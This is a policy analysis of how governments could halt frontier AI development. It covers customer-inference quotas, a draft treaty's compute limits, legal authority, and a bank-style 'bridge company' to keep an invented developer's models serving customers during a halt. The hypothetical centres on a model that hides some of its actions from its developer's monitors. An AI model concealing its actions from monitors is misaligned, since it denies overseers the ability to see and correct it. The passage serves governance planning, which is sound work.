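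Competitors can also train on a model's answers. AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would leave Chinese developers with less advanced models to copy. That is true of future models, but the rule would not protect models already on sale, and serving more customers might make them easier to copy. Developers could check large accounts and limit how many requests each can make.

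Customers who do AI research are the hardest case. The minimum restricts how the developer uses its own chips, but not what customers do with the answers. Two rival developers could each buy access to the other's model for their engineers and report the sales as external inference. A developer could also sell to an affiliated research company. Dean and Larsen are especially worried about companies using computing outside their own accounts, because this can happen without anyone explicitly lying. They want each company to state in its reports that it doesn't do this.

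The nine-month rule restricts the research itself, so it would help more if it also covered customers. But auditors would have to judge from a model's activity whether it was doing AI research, which seems feasible inside a few developers and nearly impossible across hundreds of millions of users. A regulator could catch the largest cases by counting sales to affiliates and to other AI developers as research. Small research groups would still escape the rule, and their discoveries could help everyone.

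Revenue pays for the next model. Nolan reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is around 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Even if every chip served customers during a halt, the income would help pay for data centers that could switch to training the day the halt ended.

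The plan allows this because letting companies earn money is part of its appeal. AI Futures Project worries that under a long international agreement, unused chips would accumulate and make progress very fast once the agreement collapsed. It considers this less serious for a domestic pause, which could not last long. A limit on buying new chips would address the problem directly, but it would also restrict how many customers the company could serve.

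### Existing models under a draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much longer halt. It was written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) likely to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the draft treaty, which could last for decades, but people could keep using existing AI models.

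The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, somewhat less than developers used for several well-known models of 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data center. Further training of a model that predates the treaty is limited to 10²³ operations. This lower limit would let governments prevent substantial improvements to existing models, even though they could not stop people from using the many whose weights anyone can download.

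A company serving an old model could therefore still make small changes, perhaps to fix a weakness in its safeguards. A strict 100% external-inference rule would not allow that fix, so in this respect the treaty is more practical for a company that has to keep a product safe for years.

The treaty is far stricter than the American plan in other respects. At half their rated speed, the 50,000 leftover chips in the million-chip example would reach the treaty's limit for existing models in about an hour and its limit for new ones in about 11 hours. In a month they could complete a training run more than 60 times as large as the treaty allows. The 70/25 rule would slow a developer considerably but still let it build new frontier models.

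The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because historical trends suggest that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor. The inspectors would first determine whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would initially rely on continuing physical access and later, if the technology works, on tamper-resistant devices on the chips.

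The permission to run existing models depends on those models being safe. Scher and colleagues write that if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference, or automate much of AI development, governments would have to control inference as well. Their draft does not include those controls, which they expect to be more invasive.

They wrote this in November 2025, and the second condition has since become much more pressing. In September 2026 Anthropic said AI systems had begun to automate more of the work of building themselves. The Hugging Face break-in also showed that running a model can be the immediate danger. A treaty signed now would probably need a list of approved existing models and rules about who may use them for AI research.

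### Whether the government could act now

AI Futures Project believes the US government could already require companies to slow down, with "essentially no further preparation and little setup time." A reader disputed this in a comment on the project's website, arguing that no federal law mentions allocating computing power, frontier training runs or limits on what models can do. Agencies have only the powers Congress gives them, so officials would have to stretch an older law.

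The reader considered two laws that might authorize the rule. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict foreign transactions in an emergency, but the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that it does not authorize peacetime tariffs. According to the comment, the court counted it against the government that no earlier president had used the law to impose tariffs, and a rule about AI would face the same problem. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct industry for national defense, but its purpose is to get factories to produce more. The reader doubted that a court would let officials use it to make data centers do less.

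Even with a suitable law, an agency usually needs 12 to 24 months to write a rule, and companies can then sue. The reader estimated that an enforceable rule would take four to six years from the start of a new law. In August the members of AI Futures Project estimated that coding would be fully automated between 2027 and 2030, so the rule might arrive too late.

Others replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that the government was already giving AI companies orders in 2026 without a clear legal basis. By the plan's own account, some of its measures may need approval from Congress, possibly including an agency able to compel audits. The plan also suggests that state governments or an agreement among the companies might be enough for some measures.

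The objection is strong against a lasting rule but weaker against a short emergency pause. The June order against Anthropic's models, which used export controls, took effect within hours. But export controls are a poor basis for telling a company how to use chips in its own data centers. A company might have less reason to sue over a customer minimum than over losing a product, since it could keep selling.

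A customer minimum also fits the Defense Production Act slightly better than a ban on training does, because it requires a company to supply more of a service. The government would still have to explain why national defense required the extra service, when its real aim was to stop dangerous AI work. The bills now before Congress would not solve this problem. The AI Kill Switch bill, for instance, does not regulate how a company divides its computing between customers and research.

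The reader advised drafting a law immediately, because nothing else in the plan takes as long. AI Futures Project recommends starting with a trial in which companies set aside 5% to 20% of their computing power for published safety research. Companies could agree to this without a new law, and auditors could practice on real workloads before a halt depended on their work.

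## How a bridge company for an AI developer would work, and where it differs from a bank's

Suppose a developer called Larkfield has trained a model that hides some of its actions from the company's monitors. The managers learn of this, tell nobody and keep using the model to write code for the next one. When the government finds out, it orders Larkfield to stop frontier training and stop running models for its own research. Hospitals, banks and software companies use Larkfield's older models every day, and officials no longer trust the managers to run those models.

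Larkfield is invented, but its size is realistic. The table compares it with Anthropic. The Anthropic figures come from the company's stock-market filings, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, and from *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. The chip count is an estimate by Epoch AI.

| | Larkfield | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per month | $3 billion | $5.7 billion |
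| Chips | 1 million | More than 1 million at the end of 2025 |
| Computing costs per month | $1.8 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Other costs per month | $1 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Staff | 5,000 | About 5,300 |
| Cash and short-term investments | $40 billion | $132 billion |

Anthropic's monthly figures are averages for the third quarter of 2026 and exclude $2 billion of charges for matching donations. Larkfield uses half its chips to serve customers and half for research, and its other costs split the same way, so each side costs $1.4 billion a month. Larkfield sells three models, and the newest brings in 60% of the revenue.

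### Taking control of a company that has not failed

The FDIC can take over a bank because the bank has failed. By then the shareholders have usually lost nearly everything, and the bank accepted the FDIC's powers when it took deposit insurance. Larkfield has not failed and never accepted such powers. Its cash would cover the research side's bills for more than two years even if it earned nothing. Anthropic is also far from failure. Sacra puts Anthropic's cash and available credit at $146.6 billion, about twice the $69.8 billion it has committed to pay within a year, mostly for computing.

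If the government took Larkfield's business outright, the shareholders could demand its full value, because the US Constitution requires payment for private property taken for public use. That could be a very large sum for a leading developer. After the June order, the forecasting company FutureSearch still put its middle estimate of Anthropic's value at about $1.1 trillion.

Abbott kept its plant while a court controlled what it could make there, and a bridge company could use a similar arrangement. Larkfield would keep its financial interest in the business, and a receiver would hold the voting rights. Companies already separate financial interests from voting rights. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the company's strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares. Its founders will control one share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no right to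 profits, and an independent trust can choose most of the directors. The bridge company could likewise give Larkfield non-voting shares and the receiver a single voting share.

Officials can use a bank's capital ratio to decide when to step in, but no comparable number measures the danger of AI work, so they would need other grounds for acting. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a policy blueprint, would let the government step in when an imminent threat outpaces existing safety standards, with prompt review by a court. That is a sensible basis for a halt. To set up a bridge company, officials should also have to find that they cannot rely on the managers to keep the service running and the research stopped. OpenAI did both in August, so a cooperative developer would rarely need a receiver, but Larkfield's concealment would justify one.

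A long halt could still bankrupt a developer that started with plenty of cash. Anthropic has committed to spend about $447.5 billion before 2031, and it can hardly do so without growing. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* argues that ordinary bankruptcy would be enough if an AI company ran out of money. Bankruptcy freezes assets, which is disastrous for a bank's depositors, but AI companies don't hold the money that people use to pay bills.

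That works well for a financial failure but poorly for a halt, because a bankruptcy court tries to get as much as it can for creditors, and dangerous model weights might be among the most valuable assets for sale. If Larkfield went bankrupt during the halt, the halt order would have to bind the court and any buyer too.

### What moves and what stays frozen

| | Moves to the bridge | Stays with Larkfield, frozen |
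|---|---|---|
| Models | Weights of the three models on sale | Weights of the dangerous model and all unfinished ones |
| Software and data | Software for answering customers, misuse filters, customer records | Training code, training data, results of experiments |
| Chips | Leases on the 500,000 that serve customers | Leases on the 500,000 research chips |
| Contracts | Customers, resellers, suppliers | Future data centers, purchases of training data |
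| Staff | 2,700, including 200 researchers who know the models on sale | 2,300, mostly researchers |

Banco de Portugal moved everything that its list did not exclude, then spent 16 months correcting the result. Larkfield's receiver should instead move only the items on its list. Anything forgotten then stays frozen, and at worst a service doesn't work until somebody notices what is missing.

The receiver would still need the power to change the list, but corrections would be less effective than they were in Portugal. When the central bank sent bonds back to the old bank, the new bank no longer owed the money. If the bridge company received the wrong weights, it could send them back and still have a copy.

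The weights of the three models on sale would also remain on Larkfield's computers after the transfer, whereas a deposit leaves one bank when it moves to another. Larkfield's researchers could use the weights to write code or as the starting point for a new model. The receiver could delete or encrypt every copy it found, but it could never prove that it had found them all.

A bridge could use cryptographic proofs to show auditors that it was serving only the listed models. In November Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that can prove an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights, though Sacra reports that the company has no plans to deploy it. A similar tool would not find a hidden copy at Larkfield.

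The chips raise a different problem, because the developer usually rents them. Cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI. These companies have their own interests to protect. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, Rijo reports. All three also resell its models, and Google and Amazon own stakes in it. If Larkfield's receiver lacked the FDIC's power to move contracts, a cloud provider could cancel the lease and offer Larkfield's customers its own model.

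Leaving the frozen research chips idle would cost $900 million a month. If Larkfield gave up the leases, the chips' owners would probably rent them to other developers, and a halt aimed at one company would speed up its rivals. The government could require the chips to stay idle, but then it would have to decide who pays for them.

Staff are the hardest part to divide. Many engineers work on both running models and training them, because the skills that make a model answer quickly also help make training efficient. The receiver can offer them work at the bridge but cannot make them accept it. The FDIC kept Silicon Valley Bank's employees by paying them extra for 45 days, but Larkfield's researchers might have no research to do for a year, and rivals would be eager to hire them. Researchers who left would take knowledge of how to train the next model, whereas a loan officer who leaves a bank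 may take some customers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules for frontier AI should apply to the companies that develop it instead of to particular models, partly because some risks, such as those from how a company handles secret training methods, are not properties of any model. For the same reason, the halt order should continue to cover everything Larkfield does after the bridge opens, and the bridge should be under a similar order.

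### How long the money would last

The bridge would start with $3 billion in monthly income and $1.4 billion in monthly costs. But it could not improve its models, and if the order covered only Larkfield, competitors would be free to improve theirs. Anthropic released an improved version of Fable 5 within about three months of the original, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

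Contracts would not hold customers for long. Usage charges, which fall as soon as customers send fewer requests, made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At the end of September its customers had contracted for another $13.8 billion, less than two and a half months of sales at the third-quarter rate.

No developer has kept a leading model frozen for a year while competitors improved theirs, so any estimate of how fast its revenue would decline is a guess. Some evidence suggests the decline could be slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's models were weak against competitors' in the third quarter, yet the company's revenue grew 47% from the quarter before. In a market growing that fast, a model that has fallen behind can keep earning for a while.

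The US Department of War is an example of a customer leaving quickly. It blacklisted Anthropic in March, and by mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to Fortune (2026). If a bridge lost business at that rate, its revenue would fall by about 30% a month. This is probably close to the worst case, because most customers would not be under orders to leave.

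| Monthly fall in revenue | Last month in profit | Last month in profit if it can return unused chips | Last month it can pay its bills if it saves every profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15th | 28th | 36th |
| 10% | 8th | 14th | 18th |
| 30% | 3rd | 5th | 6th |

The last column assumes that the bridge must keep paying for all 500,000 chips. The column before it assumes that chip costs fall in step with revenue, which is optimistic because if revenue falls when the bridge cuts its prices, serving the same customers still takes the same number of chips. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* quotes an analyst who thinks Anthropic can cope with falling prices as long as usage grows faster than prices fall, but a frozen model would have trouble attracting that extra usage.

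The bridge does have one advantage over an ordinary developer in that it would not have to repay the cost of developing its models, so it could undercut competitors for a time. Epoch AI points out that a model can be profitable to run and still lose its market to a rival before it has repaid that cost. The bridge could also offer customers newer models from elsewhere, though it would first have to check that they were safe. American hosting companies such as Fireworks already serve Kimi K3 from computers in the United States, using weights published by its Chinese developer.

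A halt across all the leading developers would change these estimates. The bridge's main rivals would have frozen models too, and the competition would come from smaller, foreign and open-weight developers. Revenue might then fall by less than 5% a month, or even rise.

### Whether the profits may go to the halted company

The bridge's first monthly profit of $1.6 billion is slightly more than the $1.4 billion that Larkfield's frozen side costs. If the profits went to Larkfield, it could pay for its idle research chips and its researchers' salaries with income from the business the government had taken from it. The halt would then cost the company very little for as long as the profits lasted.

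Bank resolution avoids this problem because the failed parent's investors absorb the losses. Silicon Valley Bank's parent did not even get back its own deposit. Larkfield's shareholders have done nothing to lose their claim to the profits, regardless of what its managers did, and a government that kept the profits would probably have to pay them back.

The better solution is for the bridge to save its profits until it closes. This would protect the service if revenue fell, whether or not Larkfield deserves to be punished. As the table shows, if revenue fell by 10% a month, the bridge would save about $5.9 billion in its first eight months, enough to keep the service open for another ten. If it had paid the money out, it would need a subsidy in the ninth month.

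Saving the profits would not leave Larkfield short of money, though, because the company has $40 billion of its own. It could sign leases for new data centers or buy more chips to prepare for the end of the halt. Holding back the bridge's profits would therefore accomplish little without a limit on Larkfield's own spending on chips. Lenders might also lend against the savings, since Larkfield would eventually receive them.

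### Keeping a frozen model safe

A bank's bridge can take over sound loans and leave the bad ones behind. An AI developer's bridge may take over a model with a flaw that nobody has found yet. If the model's weights are frozen, the flaw remains while attackers get better tools, including newer models from competitors.

The bridge could deal with many flaws without training. It could add a filter, change the instructions that accompany each request, block an account or send risky tasks to an older model, as Anthropic did when it brought back Fable 5. If the bridge found a serious flaw in the newest model, it might have to withdraw that model. The two older models bring in $1.2 billion a month, which is $200 million less than the bridge's costs. The bridge would therefore lose money immediately unless customers switched to the older models or it could return chips.

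Some repairs do need training, such as teaching a model to refuse a dangerous request however the user phrases it. A thousand chips running at half their rated speed would reach the draft treaty's limit for existing models, 10²³ operations, in a little over two days, so the bridge could make its repairs with a tiny fraction of its 500,000 chips.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list several disputes about what counts as training, which make the limit hard to apply. For instance, regulators would have to decide whether to count the computing used to produce artificial training data, and whether to count a run twice if it fails and has to restart. The bridge has plenty of chips for producing data, so a rule that left out that computing would let it make much larger changes than the limit suggests.

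Testing the repaired model would be a useful second check. Before customers received it, an outside evaluator could give it and the old version the same difficult tasks, and reject the repair if the new version did much better. This would take time, so the bridge should be free to add filters immediately and retrain afterwards. Like Abbott's batch tests, the comparison could miss problems.

The law would also have to allow the repairs. Under a draft statute by Ball, anyone who fine-tunes an existing model counts as the developer of the new version. That would properly make the bridge company responsible for its changes, but a halt on all development would then ban the repairs unless it included an exception for them.

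The need for revenue could also weaken the bridge's safeguards. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. The same share of Larkfield's revenue would be $150 million to $210 million a month. A manager trying to keep the bridge out of debt would have a reason to delay closing those accounts, so the receiver should not judge managers on revenue.

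### Ending the bridge

A bridge bank ends in a sale or a closure, and the failed bank never reopens. But Larkfield's bridge company could end with the halted research resuming, which is what the government was worried about.

A sale has its own danger, because the buyers with enough money and experience would mostly be other frontier developers or cloud companies, and Google is both. Open Markets Institute wants regulators to block the largest technology companies from buying OpenAI or Anthropic cheaply after a crash, because the purchase would make those companies even more dominant. A halt adds a safety reason to block such a purchase, since the buyer would gain Larkfield's weights, its customers' data and some of its engineers.

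The receiver could reduce this danger by selling the customer contracts without the weights. A bank's buyer values deposits because they come with customers, and so do an AI company's contracts. The buyer would move customers to its own models over a few months, and the receiver would then encrypt Larkfield's weights. Customers would have to test a new model, though, and the buyer could still spend the extra revenue on frontier research if the halt did not cover that research.

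Larkfield's shareholders could also receive the bridge as a separate company. Under single point of entry, the failed parent's creditors end up with shares in a successor. Larkfield's shareholders would get the shares instead because Larkfield is solvent. The successor would run existing models and host other companies' models, but would not be allowed to train new ones. It would be smaller than Larkfield and might struggle to keep good engineers without research to offer, but the models would not go to a competitor.

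If the business does return to Larkfield, the conditions for restarting training should resemble Abbott's. An outside expert would have to certify that Larkfield had fixed the problem, and a regulator would have to agree in writing. Larkfield could get its products and customers back before then, while its research stayed frozen, as long as officials trusted its managers again.

The receiver should plan early for the end of the bridge, because on the middle estimate it would stop making a profit after eight months. By then many of the frozen side's best researchers would probably have left, so reuniting the two halves would not restore the original company.

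### Which services are critical enough

The bridge described so far serves all of Larkfield's customers, but many of them could manage without it. A bridge matters most for critical operations. An AI service can be considered critical if losing it would cause serious harm before customers could switch to something else.

The CrowdStrike accident of July 2024 is an example of failing that test. A faulty update from the security company disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airports, courts and public health systems. The Open Markets Institute cites the outage to argue that the cloud is the critical part of the digital economy, and considers the AI industry neither strategically important nor vital to the economy.

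Part of the report's case against AI is out of date. The report, written in early 2026, called the industry wildly unprofitable with no clear path to profit, but Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Profitability doesn't determine whether a service is critical, though. How easily customers can leave is better evidence, and that evidence is mixed.

Many customers can leave quickly. According to Sacra, companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them when a new release changes which is better. Sacra also cites a report that Spellbook, a legal software company, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. Matt Rogers, the head of Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating" (Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026)).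 Even the Department of War moved most of its AI work in about three months, although up to a third remained.

Regulated firms would find it harder to change providers. The trade publication Forkast reports that Anthropic developed new data safeguards with more than 100 institutions, including Goldman Sachs, Citi and Visa, and expects them to make it difficult for such firms to switch. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. These figures show wide use, but not what would happen if the service stopped. An accountant who lost an AI assistant would work more slowly, but a payment company that lost its fraud checks might have to stop payments.

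The strongest evidence is the government's decision in June to let network defenders and infrastructure firms have Mythos 5 back first. Officials evidently thought these users could not wait, even though they could use the older Claude models.

From this evidence, a short list of services probably deserves a bridge:

- defending power grids, hospitals, banks and other infrastructure against hackers;
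- automated steps in medical care, payments or emergency services that staff can no longer do by hand in time;
- government work of the same kind, such as processing benefits that people need to live on.

Coding assistants are harder to classify, because losing one would delay a great deal of work but a programmer can usually change models within days. Chat subscriptions, marketing tools and most office assistants do not belong on the list. Nobody appears to have measured how much of any developer's revenue comes from critical uses. The developer may not know either, because people often use its models through another company's software.

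Customers outside the list mostly need time to switch providers, so the bridge could serve everybody for 90 days, roughly as long as the Department of War took to move most of its work, and then only the critical customers. If those were a tenth of Larkfield's business, they would bring in $300 million a month and need about 50,000 chips, which would cost $90 million a month. The smaller bridge could pay for itself if its other costs stayed below $210 million a month.

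Rivals would need enough chips to serve the customers who left the bridge, and some might not have them. Renting them the chips the bridge no longer needed would help, provided they used those chips only to serve customers.

### Does a bridge help a halt or weaken it?

The case for a bridge company is that officials hesitate to use a power that hurts bystanders. The Swiss authorities had a plan for Credit Suisse but chose not to use it, largely because they feared the consequences for everyone else. The FDA could see the infant formula shortage coming but had no plan for it. If officials could stop an AI developer without cutting off hospitals, they might act on the first serious warning instead of waiting for certainty. Acting early matters a great deal when a model could get out of control.

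The best reply is that concern about harm to customers has not held officials back. The June order took Fable 5 offline within hours, with no plan for its users. The main obstacles to a halt are the fear of falling behind China and the money at stake, and a bridge removes neither. Making halts easier to order may also lead officials to order them for bad reasons. Fortune describes a continuing feud between the government and Anthropic, in which the Secretary of War boasted of throwing the company out of the department's building. A power to take control of a developer's products would be dangerous in such a dispute, so a court would need to review its use quickly.

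June was an easy case, though, because Anthropic's customers could still use older models. If a government had to stop everything at a company like Larkfield, it would be deciding whether to cut off all the company's customers at once. A bridge would make the most difference in that case.

The case against a bridge is that its income, staff and customers sustain a company built around dangerous research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that the company would otherwise lose to its rivals. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress. A bridge would keep such a company's customers loyal and its investors eager for the halt to end.

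Defenders of a bridge can answer that the income, staff and customers would not disappear without one. If Larkfield collapsed, its customers and researchers would go to its rivals, so the dangerous work would move to companies that the halt did not cover. If the government left Larkfield intact, its managers would keep the income, staff and customers, as well as the weights. A bridge at least puts the products under somebody else's control.

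That answer is convincing when the halt covers one company but weaker when it covers all of them, because the researchers would then have nowhere to continue their work, and a developer that broke up would be harder to restart. Preserving the business does little harm over a few weeks, but over several years a bridge fits its purpose only if it shrinks on a fixed schedule, so that by the second year it serves only critical customers and earns almost nothing.

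### Alternatives to a bridge company

The simplest alternative is to leave the company whole and order it to stop specific work, as the AI Kill Switch bill would. This needs no transfer list, and the people who know the service best keep running it. It also suits a short halt or a developer that wants to comply. But the same managers hold the dangerous weights and report on their own compliance. OpenAI had trouble judging when to restart even though it had stopped voluntarily, and Larkfield's managers have already hidden a problem once.

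**Hosting by cloud companies** would build on the access to leading developers' models that Amazon, Google and Microsoft already sell. Epoch AI estimates that cloud sales of Claude brought in roughly $1 billion in 2025, about 20% to 25% of Anthropic's revenue from running its models. Microsoft's equivalent service for OpenAI's models may use up to a quarter as many chips as OpenAI's own fleet. In a halt, the government could order the developer to stop and let the cloud companies keep running its models.

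Anthropic pays for the chips that run Claude in the cloud, records the sales as its own revenue and gives the cloud companies a share. OpenAI, by contrast, has received nothing from Microsoft's sales of its models since a new agreement in April 2026. Microsoft could therefore keep serving customers during a halt without sending OpenAI any money, which is close to what a bridge would have to achieve by law.

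This is probably the fastest option for large firms, but it leaves gaps. Most of Anthropic's revenue from running its models still came from its own services, and the cloud companies would need many more chips to replace those services. Subscribers to a developer's app would lose it unless the cloud company took over the app too. The cloud companies could add filters, but they would need the developer's researchers to retrain a faulty model. Google is also a frontier developer, so it would gain customers from a competitor's halt, and the government would have to stop it from studying the competitor's weights.

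Schneier and Sanders propose **public ownership** for developers that fail financially. A public owner could stop training without fighting the company in court, and could keep products running at a loss for as long as the public needed them. Schneier and Sanders point to Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, which already have public AI laboratories.

The plan assumes companies with almost no market value, but a solvent developer would be extremely expensive to buy. The plan would also bring pay into line with the civil service and let employees who objected leave, so in a halt, experienced researchers could go to rivals or abroad. The government would both own a frontier laboratory and decide when its work is too dangerous. It would face the same pressure to stay ahead of China that makes companies reluctant to stop, and no outside regulator could overrule it.
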